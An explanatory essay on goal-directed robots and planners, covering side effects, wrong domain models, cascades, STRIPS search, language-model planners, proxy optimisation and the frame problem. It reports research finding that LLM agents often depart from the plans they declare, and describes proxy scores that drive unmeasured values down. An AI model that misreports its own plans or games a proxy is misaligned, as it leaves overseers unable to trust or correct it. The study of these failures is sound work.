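# Goal-Directed Robots: Unanticipated Consequences and the Brittleness of Autonomous Systems

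## What a goal-directed robot is, and three ways it can go wrong

A goal-directed robot is a machine that a person gives an end goal, which is a description of how the world should end up, and that works out the steps for itself. For example, if someone tells it to take a parcel to an office upstairs, it chooses the route and works out how to handle the doors and the lift. Software without a body, such as a program that books a trip or runs a port, can work the same way. A task is a step, or a group of steps, that the system chooses to reach the end goal.

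People want goal-directed robots for places where conditions vary too much to script every action. But whoever gives the order does not know in advance exactly what the robot will do, and some of its actions may cause harm.

Autonomy alone does not make a machine goal-directed. ISO's *Robotics* (2021), the international vocabulary standard for the field, defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention, and it requires only "a degree of autonomy" of a robot. A welding arm on a car line and a machine that finds its own way around a hospital therefore both count as robots, although people work out the arm's steps in advance and the hospital machine works out its own as it moves.

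### Who works out the steps

An engineer programs the welding arm point by point to move into position, close the gun, hold, release and return. Car bodies arrive in the same place at the same angle, and a fence keeps people out. In *Automated Planning and Acting*, a textbook on how machines choose and carry out actions, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso observe that the designer of a manufacturing robot does the deliberating, which is the reasoning about which actions to take and how. The designer also fixes a "functioning envelope", the range of variation the design allows. When conditions fall outside that range, the system enters a failure mode and a person takes over.

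The same textbook contrasts this with a service robot, whose engineers don't write out the whole sequence of actions for each object and door. A user asks the robot to bring an object to room 2. The robot's planner, which searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to the goal, produces a few broad tasks: go to the room where the object is, fetch it, go to room 2 and deliver it. Getting out of a room breaks down further into moving to the door, opening it, going through and closing it. Opening the door breaks down into identifying the type of door, moving close to the knob, grasping it, turning it and pulling. The robot leaves much of this detail until it reaches the door, because it can't sense the type of door until then.

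A planner chooses steps by predicting their effects with a domain model, which describes the facts it tracks, the actions it can take, and what each action changes. In the lecture slides *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Nau (2025) writes the core of this model as s′ = γ(s, a), where s is the current state, a is an action, and γ gives the predicted next state, s′. A plan is a chain of such predictions, and it is correct according to the model if the last predicted state satisfies the end goal.

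Good predictions are hard to make. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2014), in *The actor's view of automated planning and acting*, argue that their field has worked more on faster search than on models that predict well, and that the usual descriptions of actions are often too abstract to be very useful to a machine that has to act. One solution is to simplify the world until a crude model is good enough. Nau's example is the Kiva warehouse, now owned by Amazon. Its robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor, slide under a portable shelf, lift it and carry it to a human picker. Software selects the nearest robot and the right shelf, and the layout of the building leaves little else to decide. The welding arm and the service robot are therefore two ends of a scale. The textbook's rule is that a machine needs more deliberation the more independently it works and the more varied the situations it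 faces.

### One open door, three failures

The service robot's recipe for leaving a room ends with closing the door. That step does nothing to get the object into room 2, and is presumably there because whoever wrote the recipe thought that doors should be closed. If a planner is given only the end goal "object in room 2" instead of the recipe, and is asked for the shortest plan, it will omit the step. The robot will then deliver the object a little sooner and leave the door open. If that was a fire door, the building is now less safe, even though the robot did everything it was asked to do.

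The open door is a side effect, a change the robot makes while pursuing its goal that is not part of the goal. Most side effects, such as battery drain and wheel wear, don't matter. A negative side effect is one that people would object to. The cause here is an underspecified goal, one that leaves out things its author cares about. The failure is a plan that is correct, in that every prediction in it came true, but harmful.

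Now suppose the designers have added a rule that fire doors must be closed. In the domain model, this door swings shut by itself, but its closer broke last week. The robot passes through and the model records the door as closed, although it is still open. The hazard is the same as before, but this time the failure comes from an error in the domain model.

A wrong model of this kind is a common source of brittleness, a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ slightly from those a system was designed, trained or tested for. A broken door closer is a small change, as is a slippery floor or a steep slope, where Ghallab and colleagues say a robot vacuum cleaner or lawn mower may stop working properly.

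The remaining failure is a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each makes further failures more likely. Suppose the fire door stays open, and a separate control system parks the lifts whenever a fire door has been open for a minute. Other delivery robots, which now have no lift, queue in the corridor. The queue blocks a trolley of medicines, and a ward gets them late. The damage came from the way the parts depended on each other. The control system followed its rule correctly, and the robots in the queue may have had good models of their own corridor.

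Larger systems have many more of these links. The 2014 paper by Ghallab and colleagues describes management software for a car terminal with over 120,000 storage places, inspired by the one at Bremen. Each ship, gate, truck and storage area has its own procedure, which has to coordinate with the next. If one gate's procedure mistakenly reported that the gate was full, the ship could not unload and the trucks would have nothing to move.

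This notation distinguishes the three failures more precisely. When a plan is correct but harmful, the real state matches γ(s, a) on every fact the model tracks and the end goal holds, but something outside the goal has changed for the worse. When the domain model is wrong, the real state differs from γ(s, a). In a cascade, one system's final state becomes another system's starting state, which the second system's designers did not anticipate.

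One kind of failure falls in between. If a domain model contains no fact about whether doors are open, the plan still reaches its goal exactly as predicted, so it counts as correct but harmful. But adding a clause about the door to the goal could not have prevented the harm, because the planner had no way to represent whether the door was open. The model has to be fixed first, although the goal was also incomplete.

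### Why one remedy will not do

The robot's predictions were already right when it chose the harmful plan, so a better map and a faster search would only make it leave the fire door open more reliably. It would help to specify more fully what people care about, penalize changes that the goal did not call for, or have a person check the plan before it runs.

None of that would have helped with the broken closer. The robot already had the rule about fire doors, and its own record showed that it had complied. The remedy for a wrong domain model is to check it against the world, with a sensor that detects whether the door really closed, trials in buildings that differ from the laboratory, and a handover to a person when the readings stop matching the predictions. Simplifying the world, as the warehouse did, also helps.

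Even a flawless robot would prevent only the cascades that start with the robot. The lifts will still stop when a cleaner wedges the door. To limit the spread, somebody has to change the links between systems, for example by lengthening the delay before the lifts park or adding a second route for medicines.

After a failure, one can roughly tell a bad goal from a bad domain model by asking whether the same plan would still cause harm in a world that matched the model exactly. If so, the goal was at fault, and if not, the model was. Whether the damage spread is a separate question, because a cascade can start from a bad goal, a bad model or a snapped cable.

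### Merton and Wiener

Social scientists studied the general problem before engineers did. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, on why deliberate action so often has results that nobody meant. An unanticipated consequence, for machines as for people, is a result that those who ordered or designed the action did not foresee. Merton was careful to say that such results need not be bad ones. He listed five sources of them, with human beings in mind, and they carry over to machines unevenly:

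- Ignorance carries over directly. It is the fact missing from the domain model. Merton added that finding things out costs time and effort, so that people often have good reason to act on what little they know. Ghallab and colleagues reason in the same way about robots, for which minor mistakes and second attempts often cost less than exhaustive modelling. That holds only while the mistakes stay minor.
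- Error carries over too, above all the form that Merton stressed, the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. The welding arm's fixed path amounts to that assumption, and the fence and the conveyor are there to keep it true.
- The third source is an immediate interest so strong that a person shuts out every other result. A planner has no interests, but the outcome can look much the same. If the end goal is the only thing that counts in the search, a plan that ruins something else scores as well as one that doesn't.
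- Basic values, in Merton's account, move people to act without regard to further consequences, because the act itself seems right or necessary. This belongs to the people who commission machines. It is hard to find anything in a planner that corresponds to it.
- A self-defeating prediction is a public forecast that changes the behaviour it was about. It carries over only where others respond to what the machine does. Routing software that sends every driver down the one empty road has this problem, and a robot alone in a corridor does not.

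The idea of a machine with an end goal took shape a few years later. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a "final condition". A torpedo that seeks its target has such a condition, while a clock, though orderly, does not. They compared this with a person lifting a glass of water, who selects a purpose and does not command particular muscles. They also described a control malfunction in which a machine chasing a moving light overshoots, corrects too hard, overshoots further and misses. In describing it, they did not consider whether the goal was worth reaching.

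Norbert Wiener, the mathematician among the three, returned to that omission in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started with checkers programs that could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He took this to refute the view that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in. He then imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine in charge of a "push-button war", trained on war games because nobody could survive enough real wars to supply the data. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win under those rules even as the country is destroyed.

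Both are correct but harmful plans, though the war machine also has a wrong picture of the world. Wiener expected the techniques of such a war to change so fast that experience would be out of date by the time anyone had gathered enough of it. He said little about failures that spread from one system to another.

In the article's best-known line, Wiener urges people to make sure that the purpose in the machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Readers tend to leave out the condition before it, which limits the warning to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they have started, because the action is too fast and irrevocable. A badly stated goal is much less dangerous in a slow machine that someone is watching. Even with an off switch, though, a person has to know when to use it. Wiener compared this problem to that of patients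 who have sound muscles but cannot stand up because they have no sense of where their limbs are.

All this is thin evidence. The factory and the war are thought experiments, and Wiener drew the rest of his support from fables such as the sorcerer's apprentice. The checkers programs were real and used strategies that their programmers had not foreseen, but they harmed nobody.

### Unforeseen by whom

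Wiener allowed that people may, in principle, be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build sooner or later, so he did not treat "unanticipated" consequences as impossible to anticipate. He worried that the understanding might come long after the machine had finished.

The fire door example supports this. The visitor who asked for the parcel did not know that a door would stay open. But if the domain model tracks doors, the planner's list of predicted states included "door open" before the robot moved, with no weight attached. A fire officer reading the plan would have objected at once. The broken closer is harder to foresee because it appears nowhere in the plan, so someone had to inspect the door. For the stopped lifts, one engineer knew what the robots do and another knew the rule about fire doors, so only someone who had heard from both could have foreseen the failure.

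A claim that nobody could have foreseen a result needs checking against what the plan contained, what an inspection would have found, who could have connected the relevant facts, and whether there was time to do so. A person can read a parcel delivery plan in a minute while the robot waits. If software makes and carries out thousands of plans in that minute, a person has no time to read them, so the checking has to happen before anyone switches the software on.

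## How a planner turns an end goal into tasks

A classical planner represents the world as a list of facts and searches for actions that would make the facts that define the goal true. Much of the notation comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program from around 1970 that planned for a wheeled robot named Shakey. Many newer robots get their tasks from a language model, which works without such a list, so their plans are harder to check before the robot moves.

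A robot in a storeroom has to take the parcel beside it to a loading dock. A pallet blocks the short aisle to the dock, and the only free space to push it into is the doorway of a fire exit. The robot could also take a longer route through four other rooms.

### Facts, actions and a goal

In the initial state, the robot and the parcel are in the storeroom, the gripper is empty, the pallet is in the aisle and the fire exit is clear. The end goal is a single fact, "parcel at dock". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the state or deletes from it.

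| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up parcel | robot and parcel in the same place; gripper empty | robot holds parcel | parcel in that place; gripper empty |
| Drop parcel | robot holds parcel | parcel where the robot is; gripper empty | robot holds parcel |
| Move to a neighbouring place | robot next to it; way clear | robot in new place | robot in old place |
| Push pallet | robot in storeroom; pallet in aisle | aisle clear; pallet in exit doorway | pallet in aisle; exit clear |

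To predict what an action does, the planner removes the facts that the action deletes from the current state and inserts the facts that it adds. In the notation of the previous section, γ(s, a) = (s − delete(a)) ∪ add(a), provided that every precondition of a appears in s. Facts that the action doesn't list stay the same. Designers therefore don't have to specify that the walls stay in place when a robot moves, but the model is wrong about any effect they forgot to list.

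Two plans end with the parcel at the dock, which is all the goal requires:

- Plan A is to pick up the parcel, push the pallet into the fire-exit doorway, move down the aisle and drop the parcel. It takes 4 actions.
- Plan B is to pick up the parcel, make five moves round through the other rooms and drop it. It takes 7.

If every action costs 1, the planner returns Plan A.

### How the search gets there

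A person can find both plans by looking at the floor, but a planner has to search through possible states, and their number doubles with each true-or-false fact in the model. Thirty facts allow 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. The planner therefore uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide where to search first.

The standard method, A* search, gives each state a score f = g + h, where g is the cost of the actions taken so far and h is the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. The planner continues from the state with the lowest f. If h never overestimates, the planner returns a plan with the lowest possible total cost.

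Designers can write a heuristic by hand for each kind of job, but a technique called delete relaxation derives one from the domain model automatically. It assumes that actions never make a true fact false. In the relaxed problem, a robot that has moved from the storeroom to the dock is in both places, and a parcel it has picked up is both in the gripper and on the floor. This assumption makes the problem easier to solve, and the cost of a plan that solves it serves as h.

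Every real plan also works in the relaxed problem, so the lowest-cost relaxed plan never costs more than the lowest-cost real plan, and it can cost less. If the robot also had to finish in the storeroom, the real cost would rise from 4 to 5, but the relaxed cost would stay at 4, because in the relaxed problem the robot is still in the storeroom after it moves elsewhere. Finding the lowest-cost relaxed plan can be slow in large problems, so working planners usually approximate it. Some approximations overestimate the cost, and a planner that uses them may miss the lowest-cost real plan.

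For the parcel, the scores come out as follows:

| What the robot has done so far | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Picked up the parcel | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Picked it up, pushed the pallet | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Picked it up, pushed the pallet, moved to the dock | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Finished Plan A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Picked up the parcel, made the first move of the long way | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The last row has an h of 4 because the quickest way to finish from there is to turn back and push the pallet. The search follows the 4s to the dock and stops. It never finishes building Plan B, so it never compares three extra actions with a blocked exit.

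The planner returns Plan A because the goal includes nothing about the exit. Delete relaxation does ignore the deletion of "exit clear", but this affects only the estimate h. When the planner works out the real state after the push, it deletes "exit clear", so the fact is missing from the final list. The planner would return the same plan even with a perfect heuristic.

Suppose somebody adds "exit clear" to the goal. At the start, h is still 4, because in the relaxed problem the push does no damage. Once the planner considers the real push, the exit is blocked and no action in the table can clear it, so the search gives up on that branch and eventually returns Plan B. Now give the robot one more action, pulling the pallet back out of the doorway. The cheapest plan is then to deliver the parcel as in Plan A, go back to the storeroom and pull the pallet out, for a total of 6 actions. The exit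 is clear at the end, as the goal requires, and blocked in the meantime. (Penalties on unrequested changes can also alter the robot's choice, and a later section covers them.)

A goal about the final state can't rule this out, so some planners also accept conditions on the states along the way. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, describes goals that require a plan to reach a state called Target without entering one called Bad. He also drops the classical assumption that only the robot changes anything, and includes changes it can't control, such as a forklift driver leaving a second pallet in the aisle. The planner looks for a set of states that excludes Bad and that no uncontrollable change can lead out of. The robot must also be able to reach Target through its own actions without leaving the set.

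This is a much stronger guarantee than a list of actions gives, and often nobody can provide it. Sifakis notes that for complex environments, theory doesn't guarantee that a suitable plan exists. In practice, machines plan a limited number of steps ahead, using heuristics and ready-made plan skeletons. Someone must also have labelled the blocked exit as Bad.

### Recipes in place of open search

A hierarchical task network, or HTN, begins with a task to carry out and splits it into smaller tasks until only basic actions remain. People write the rules for splitting, which planners call methods. The recipe for leaving a room in the previous section, with its final step of closing the door, is one. For the parcel, an engineer might write these:

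- To deliver a parcel, pick it up, travel to the destination and drop it.
- To travel when the aisle is clear, move down the aisle.
- To travel when the aisle is blocked, take the long way round.

These methods cut a large set of possible sequences down to one, so the planner returns Plan B straight away. Pushing the pallet is still among the robot's actions, but no method uses it, so the planner never evaluates it.

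The exit stays clear here because of how the engineer wrote the methods, perhaps without considering fire safety. If a colleague later adds the method "to travel when the aisle is blocked, clear the obstruction and move down the aisle", Plan A becomes available again, and a planner designed to favor short plans will choose it. But with only the original methods, the planner finds no plan if someone locks one of the rooms on the long way, even when a supervisor would gladly have the pallet moved somewhere else. People also have to write methods for every kind of situation.

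### Language models that propose the tasks

A language-model planner uses a large language model, often one with vision, to propose the tasks that lead to a goal. Nobody has to write methods for it, because the model has learned how people do things from text, pictures and video. The planner can't move motors itself, so it passes each task to a controller.

Some controllers are conventional software, such as a navigation program that computes a route on a map. Others are vision-language-action models, which combine image recognition, language processing and action control (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*). These models take camera images and an instruction and output movement commands directly.

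Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system of this kind for physical robots. A model called the orchestrator breaks a request into steps, judges when each step is complete, and can call digital tools such as web search. It also calls the vision-language-action model as a tool, using instructions in ordinary language. If a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The action model splits this instruction into segments of a few seconds, such as picking the jacket out of the wardrobe, and may split those into smaller motions, such as closing the gripper.

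This looks a lot like a hierarchical task network without written methods. The developers tested it on eight long tasks with two-armed robots. The action model alone made at most 44% progress on a task, while the full system often came close to 80%. The choice of planner also mattered, since planning failures rose from 9% to 25.5% when a general-purpose model was used as the orchestrator. These are the developers' own tests, but they fit the finding in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that skill at short movements does not by itself produce reliable long plans.

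Google has kept this division of labour since. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a newer planning model that developers connect to either action models or navigation software. In one demonstration, it calls the walking and arm controls of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new version of the action model in November 2026.

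The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses pictures as well as words to describe a subtask. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for physical robots in which a user might ask for a clean kitchen. A high-level model writes the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door". Those words don't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, so another model, built from an image generator, draws what each camera should see shortly afterwards if the subtask goes well. An action model of about 5 billion parameters takes in the text, the drawings, recent camera images and the robot's joint positions, and outputs a short run of movements. The robot often performs only part of that run before the model predicts a new one.

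A person can stand in for the high-level model and talk the robot through a new job step by step. The team guided a robot this way to put a sweet potato into an air fryer. After training on such sessions, the high-level model can give the instructions itself.

### The missing list of effects

The action model in π0.7 learns by adjusting its parameters θ to maximize

E[log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t)],

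where a stands for the actions over the next H time steps, o for what the robot has recently observed, and C for the prompt, which contains the instruction and any drawings. In other words, training makes the recorded actions as likely as possible, given what the robot saw and what its instructions were. Nothing in the formula plays the part of γ, which predicts the next state. The model may well have learned a good deal about how pallets and doors behave, but that knowledge is spread over billions of parameters. The domain model has become implicit.

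For the parcel delivery, a language-model planner might propose two tasks, "move the pallet out of the way" and "carry the parcel to the dock". A fire officer reading this plan would see nothing to object to, because it doesn't specify where the pallet will go. The action model determines that while the arm is moving. In contrast, the classical planner's Plan A lists the facts it would make false, including "exit clear".

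Current systems do write down parts of what a domain model would contain:

- The drawings in π0.7 are predictions of a sort, and a drawing might show the pallet in the doorway if a camera faces that way. But they cover only the near future and only what the cameras see, and the arm can still do something else.
- *HumanCLAW* (2026), which works with a simulated human body, has a language model choose each move from a fixed set of skills. That brings back a list of possible actions, though not a list of what each one changes.
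- *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* has the planner keep a running written memory as it works, which gives a person part of the state to read.
- Success checks compare the outcome with the task. Hansen and Xu report that their model puts video frames into the right one of five bands of progress 57.4% of the time. Such a check can tell whether the light bulb is tight, but it has no reason to look at the fire exit.

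A language model has a real advantage over the classical planner, which will block the exit every time unless somebody has written down that exits matter. The language model was probably trained on many texts saying that people should keep fire exits clear, and it may choose the long way without being told. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* relies on this sort of common sense as one layer of safety, and gives the example of recognising that spilled liquid on a floor is a slip hazard. Hansen and Xu report that their model halts a humanoid robot when a person comes near. But these are the company's own evaluations, and good average behaviour doesn't let anyone look up what a particular plan will do.

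Some developers are putting explicit structure back. In *HarnessPAI* (2026), a written program directs the robot's learned movements and checks them as it goes. The program stays fixed during a run, and the system revises it between runs based on what failed. *HarnessPAI* reports improvements on robot arms, household robots, a robot vacuum and a walking robot. A person can read the program before a run, unlike the parameters of an action model. But the program still lists steps and checks, so it will miss any side effect it has no check for.

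### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

Even without a list of effects, a person could read the proposed tasks and approve them, but this is useful only if the system then follows its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do so. These agents are software systems, usually built on a language model, that plan and act through tools in repeated steps. The tests used no physical robots, although one of the four benchmarks simulates household chores.

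The team ran three language models on each benchmark, three times over. In the baseline condition, the agent made no plan. It chose an action, saw the result and chose the next one, a loop known as ReAct. In another condition, the agent first wrote a plan and then entered the same loop with the plan in front of it. A rule-based checker compared the plan with what the agent did, and counted the plan as kept if every step it could score appeared in the declared order. These are the shares of runs that kept the plan:

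| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (134 simulated household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (1,341 website tasks) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (204 website tasks) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which excludes the 12.1% figure. The paper's discussion of WebArena also gives higher figures than its results table, so the numbers for that benchmark should be read with some caution.

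Longer plans fared worse. On the household tasks, agents kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. A plan for a real warehouse or kitchen could easily have more than seven steps.

These percentages are imprecise because it is often unclear whether an agent has kept to a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed only 71% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the checker's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other. Even so, the 25% figure would have to be very far off for the true rate to be one a supervisor could rely on.

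An agent is sometimes right to leave its plan. If it expects a tomato in the fridge and finds none, it should look on the countertop. The checker also allows extra actions between the declared steps, so it can miss side effects. An agent that declared "pick up parcel, go to dock, drop parcel" would still count as following its plan if it pushed a pallet into a fire exit along the way.

In another condition, the agent declared one of four planning styles, and ordinary program code forced it to work in that style. The styles were a fixed plan, a plan revised after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals, and a search that tries several complete plans and keeps the best result. The team also ran each style on every task. With the best style for each benchmark, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs.

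The 92% comes from the search style, which carried out about three candidate plans per household task and reset the simulation before each one. A physical robot can't reset the warehouse between attempts. But retries don't explain the whole gain, since the hierarchical style reached 84% on the same tasks without trying alternative plans. When the model chose the style itself, it reached 72%, and across the benchmarks Oota and colleagues found no reliable sign that the models matched the style to the task.

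Plans that looked good did not reliably succeed, either. Another language model graded the household plans from 0 to 3, and the correlation between grade and success never exceeded 0.181. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 in the condition where it succeeded less than half the time. A reviewer who approves plans because they read well may therefore learn very little about what will happen.

Code that holds an agent to its plan makes the written steps more trustworthy, but it can't supply what the steps leave out. If the plan says "move the pallet out of the way", an agent that follows it exactly can still put the pallet in the doorway.

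## Why a plan that reaches the goal can do unforeseen harm

In the storeroom, the planner blocked the fire exit because the person who wrote the goal didn't mention it. Harm can also occur when a domain model omits an effect of an action, or when a learned model contains far more than the person writing the goal knows about.

### What the goal leaves out

A robot pursuing an incomplete goal can damage much of what the goal omits, even if the goal doesn't require that damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out mathematically when this happens.

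In this model, the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so that at the limit more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person can tell the robot about only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot then raises a score, called the proxy, that depends only on those J attributes, until it is as high as the constraint permits.

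If the robot settles in a state, every omitted attribute must be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed part of the shared resource to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not yet have settled.

Their illustration is a piece of software that ranks posts for users. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which stands for the users' limited attention. The designers can measure revenue and engagement more easily than well-being, so they ask for the highest sum of those two. If the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and none can fall below zero, the ranking might pass through these states:

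| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises with each step in the table, while the total rises and then falls. In the last step, the software gains 0.14 on the proxy but loses 2 on what it doesn't measure, so anyone watching only the proxy would miss the fall in the total.

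The main theorem is more general. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually takes the total value below any given level, however low. This requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, which is typical when each attribute brings diminishing returns. When this condition fails, a robot can maximize at least one incomplete proxy while the total keeps returning to some fixed level.

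The floors in the table are at zero, so the damage stops at 14.14. If all four values had started at 2, for a total of 8, the same final state would have been an improvement.

A parcel delivery fits these assumptions only in part. The pallet takes up floor space, which is a shared resource. But "parcel at dock" is a goal that the robot can finish, so it stops after blocking one exit. The theorem applies better to a standing instruction to maximize something, such as parcels per hour. Wiener's bottle factory had that kind of instruction. The theorem also describes the long run in an idealized world, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did not test it on a real system.

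They also show that an incomplete goal can be useful for a while. In the first row of the table, revenue and engagement are so low that raising them takes little from the rest, so asking for them is right until all four values reach 5. A person can get steady improvement up to that point by repeatedly naming the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of the shared resource. This requires that the robot waste nothing and that it change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. Wiener attached much the same condition to his warning. If the robot may waste resources, switching it off at once is the only choice that is safe in the worst case.

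A goal can go wrong through a small addition as well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a constructed example in which the score gives slight credit for a means to the end. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, and its designers add 5 points for each minute on the charger, because a charged robot delivers more. If a delivery takes more than 20 minutes from start to finish, the robot scores more by staying on the charger for good. The credit in the paper's example is also a twentieth of the credit for the end, and the policy with the highest average score stays at the means. (A later section takes up the argument that capable systems would acquire power as a means to other goals.)

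### What the domain model leaves out

A carefully chosen goal helps little if the planner wrongly predicts the effects of actions. Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, sums up the difficulty in three questions: which facts remain true when someone performs an action (the frame problem), which facts must change (the ramification problem), and when it is reasonable to assume that the action will succeed (the qualification problem).

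A robot that paints a red crate blue and then carries it into the garden illustrates the frame problem. Its designer has written one rule for how painting affects colour and another for how moving affects position. In ordinary logic, these rules don't imply that the crate is still blue in the garden, because neither rules out that moving the crate changed its colour. The designer could add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* points out that M actions and N properties need almost M × N such rules. With 50 actions and 200 properties, that is nearly 10,000 rules.

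STRIPS solves this by leaving unchanged every fact that an action doesn't list. The method requires the planner to have complete information, according to lecture slides from York University. Other solutions exist for richer logics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

Winslett illustrates ramifications with a living room that has two ventilation ducts in the floor. An object on a duct blocks it, and if both ducts are blocked the room becomes stuffy. Suppose a newspaper already covers one duct, and a tidying robot moves the television onto the other. The action adds "television on second duct" and deletes "television on floor". The room also becomes stuffy, but only because the newspaper was already covering the first duct, so a designer who thinks about one action at a time can easily miss this effect.

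Basic STRIPS ignores this problem by assuming that an action has only its listed effects. A designer can extend it with general rules, called axioms. One axiom could make the room stuffy whenever both ducts are blocked, and the planner would apply it after every action, no matter which object had moved. The designer would still have to know about this effect to write the axiom. Ivankovic and Haslum (2015), in *Optimal Planning with Axioms*, note that axioms can make a problem shorter to write and easier to solve, but that few planners supported them at the time, especially among those that find optimal plans.

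The standard formalism also assumes that the qualification problem does not arise. In the storeroom, the listed preconditions for picking up a parcel are that the robot and the parcel are in the same place and the gripper is empty. But the parcel might be strapped to a shelf, frozen to the floor or too heavy for the arm, and nobody could list every such obstacle. STRIPS treats the listed preconditions as enough, so the robot may try to lift a strapped parcel and pull the shelf over.

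People plan like this as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gives the example of a plan for getting to an airport, which an earthquake, a meteor strike or a road accident could disrupt. It is reasonable to ignore the first two and often the third. The entry concludes that "acceptance of a plan, unlike acceptance of a proof, is risky." A robot's designers accept that risk for anyone standing near the shelf.

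A missed ramification is harder to notice than a missed precondition, which people usually discover because the action fails and the goal isn't reached. When a ramification is missed, the television still reaches the right place, so nobody has a reason to check what else the action did.

The frame problem led philosophers to ask more broadly how a robot could ever establish that it had revised everything it needed to. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates the cup's position, but there was a spoon in the cup, which has moved too. Most symbolic programs update only the facts that an action is expected to change, so they would still list the spoon as being in the cupboard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that anything could turn out to be relevant. Engineers can avoid this problem in a warehouse with a fixed list of objects by going through the list, but they have no such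 list for a stranger's kitchen.

### Goals written for a model nobody has read

An engineer who writes four actions by hand knows all four. A planner that draws on a large learned model may also be able to stack, unscrew, tape over and unplug things. Going from four actions to 40 raises the number of possible four-step plans from 256 to 2.56 million. Most of these plans achieve nothing, but whoever writes the goal has to rule out the harmful ones among those that work.

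Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, reach a similar worry by asking what that person knows. In the past, they argue, the same people often wrote the domain model and the goal together, so the goal covered the parts of the modelled world that mattered. When a program learns the model from data, its users may know little about what it contains. They list six ways in which a goal can then go wrong:

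- The user doesn't realize that a side effect is possible. Someone who asks a robot to cross a room may not think of the vase in its path.
- The user misunderstands what a fact in the model refers to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small".
- The model has a fact for the thing the user cares about, but the user doesn't know it is there.
- The model has no such fact, so the user can't mention it directly.
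- The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and the user relies on that.
- The user expects the machine to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another person would.

Hand-written models have some of these problems too. The paper argues that learning the model makes several of them more likely, because writing a model forces people to think about the world it describes. That is plausible, but this is a position paper and doesn't measure how often each problem occurs. The argument doesn't depend on how many actions the machine has, since a small learned model that nobody has read would raise the same concern.

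The last item on the list is more urgent now that many robots take instructions in ordinary language, although language-model planners can supply some of the missing common sense.

Klassen and colleagues argue that learned models can make side effects easier to detect. An engineer who writes a model for one job tends to include only the facts that the job needs. A general-purpose learned model may have a much larger vocabulary, with facts about vases, doors and spilled oil, so a planner can detect that a plan would change one of them even if the user never thought of it. In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and the oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. Because the model tracks which squares have oil on them, the planner can find a plan in which the truck cleans a few of those squares.

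The researchers wrote the facts about oil into that example by hand, so it doesn't show that a learned model would contain them. A program that learns only the effects relevant to a particular goal would miss the oil. Klassen and colleagues therefore want learning methods to capture more effects than the goal requires.

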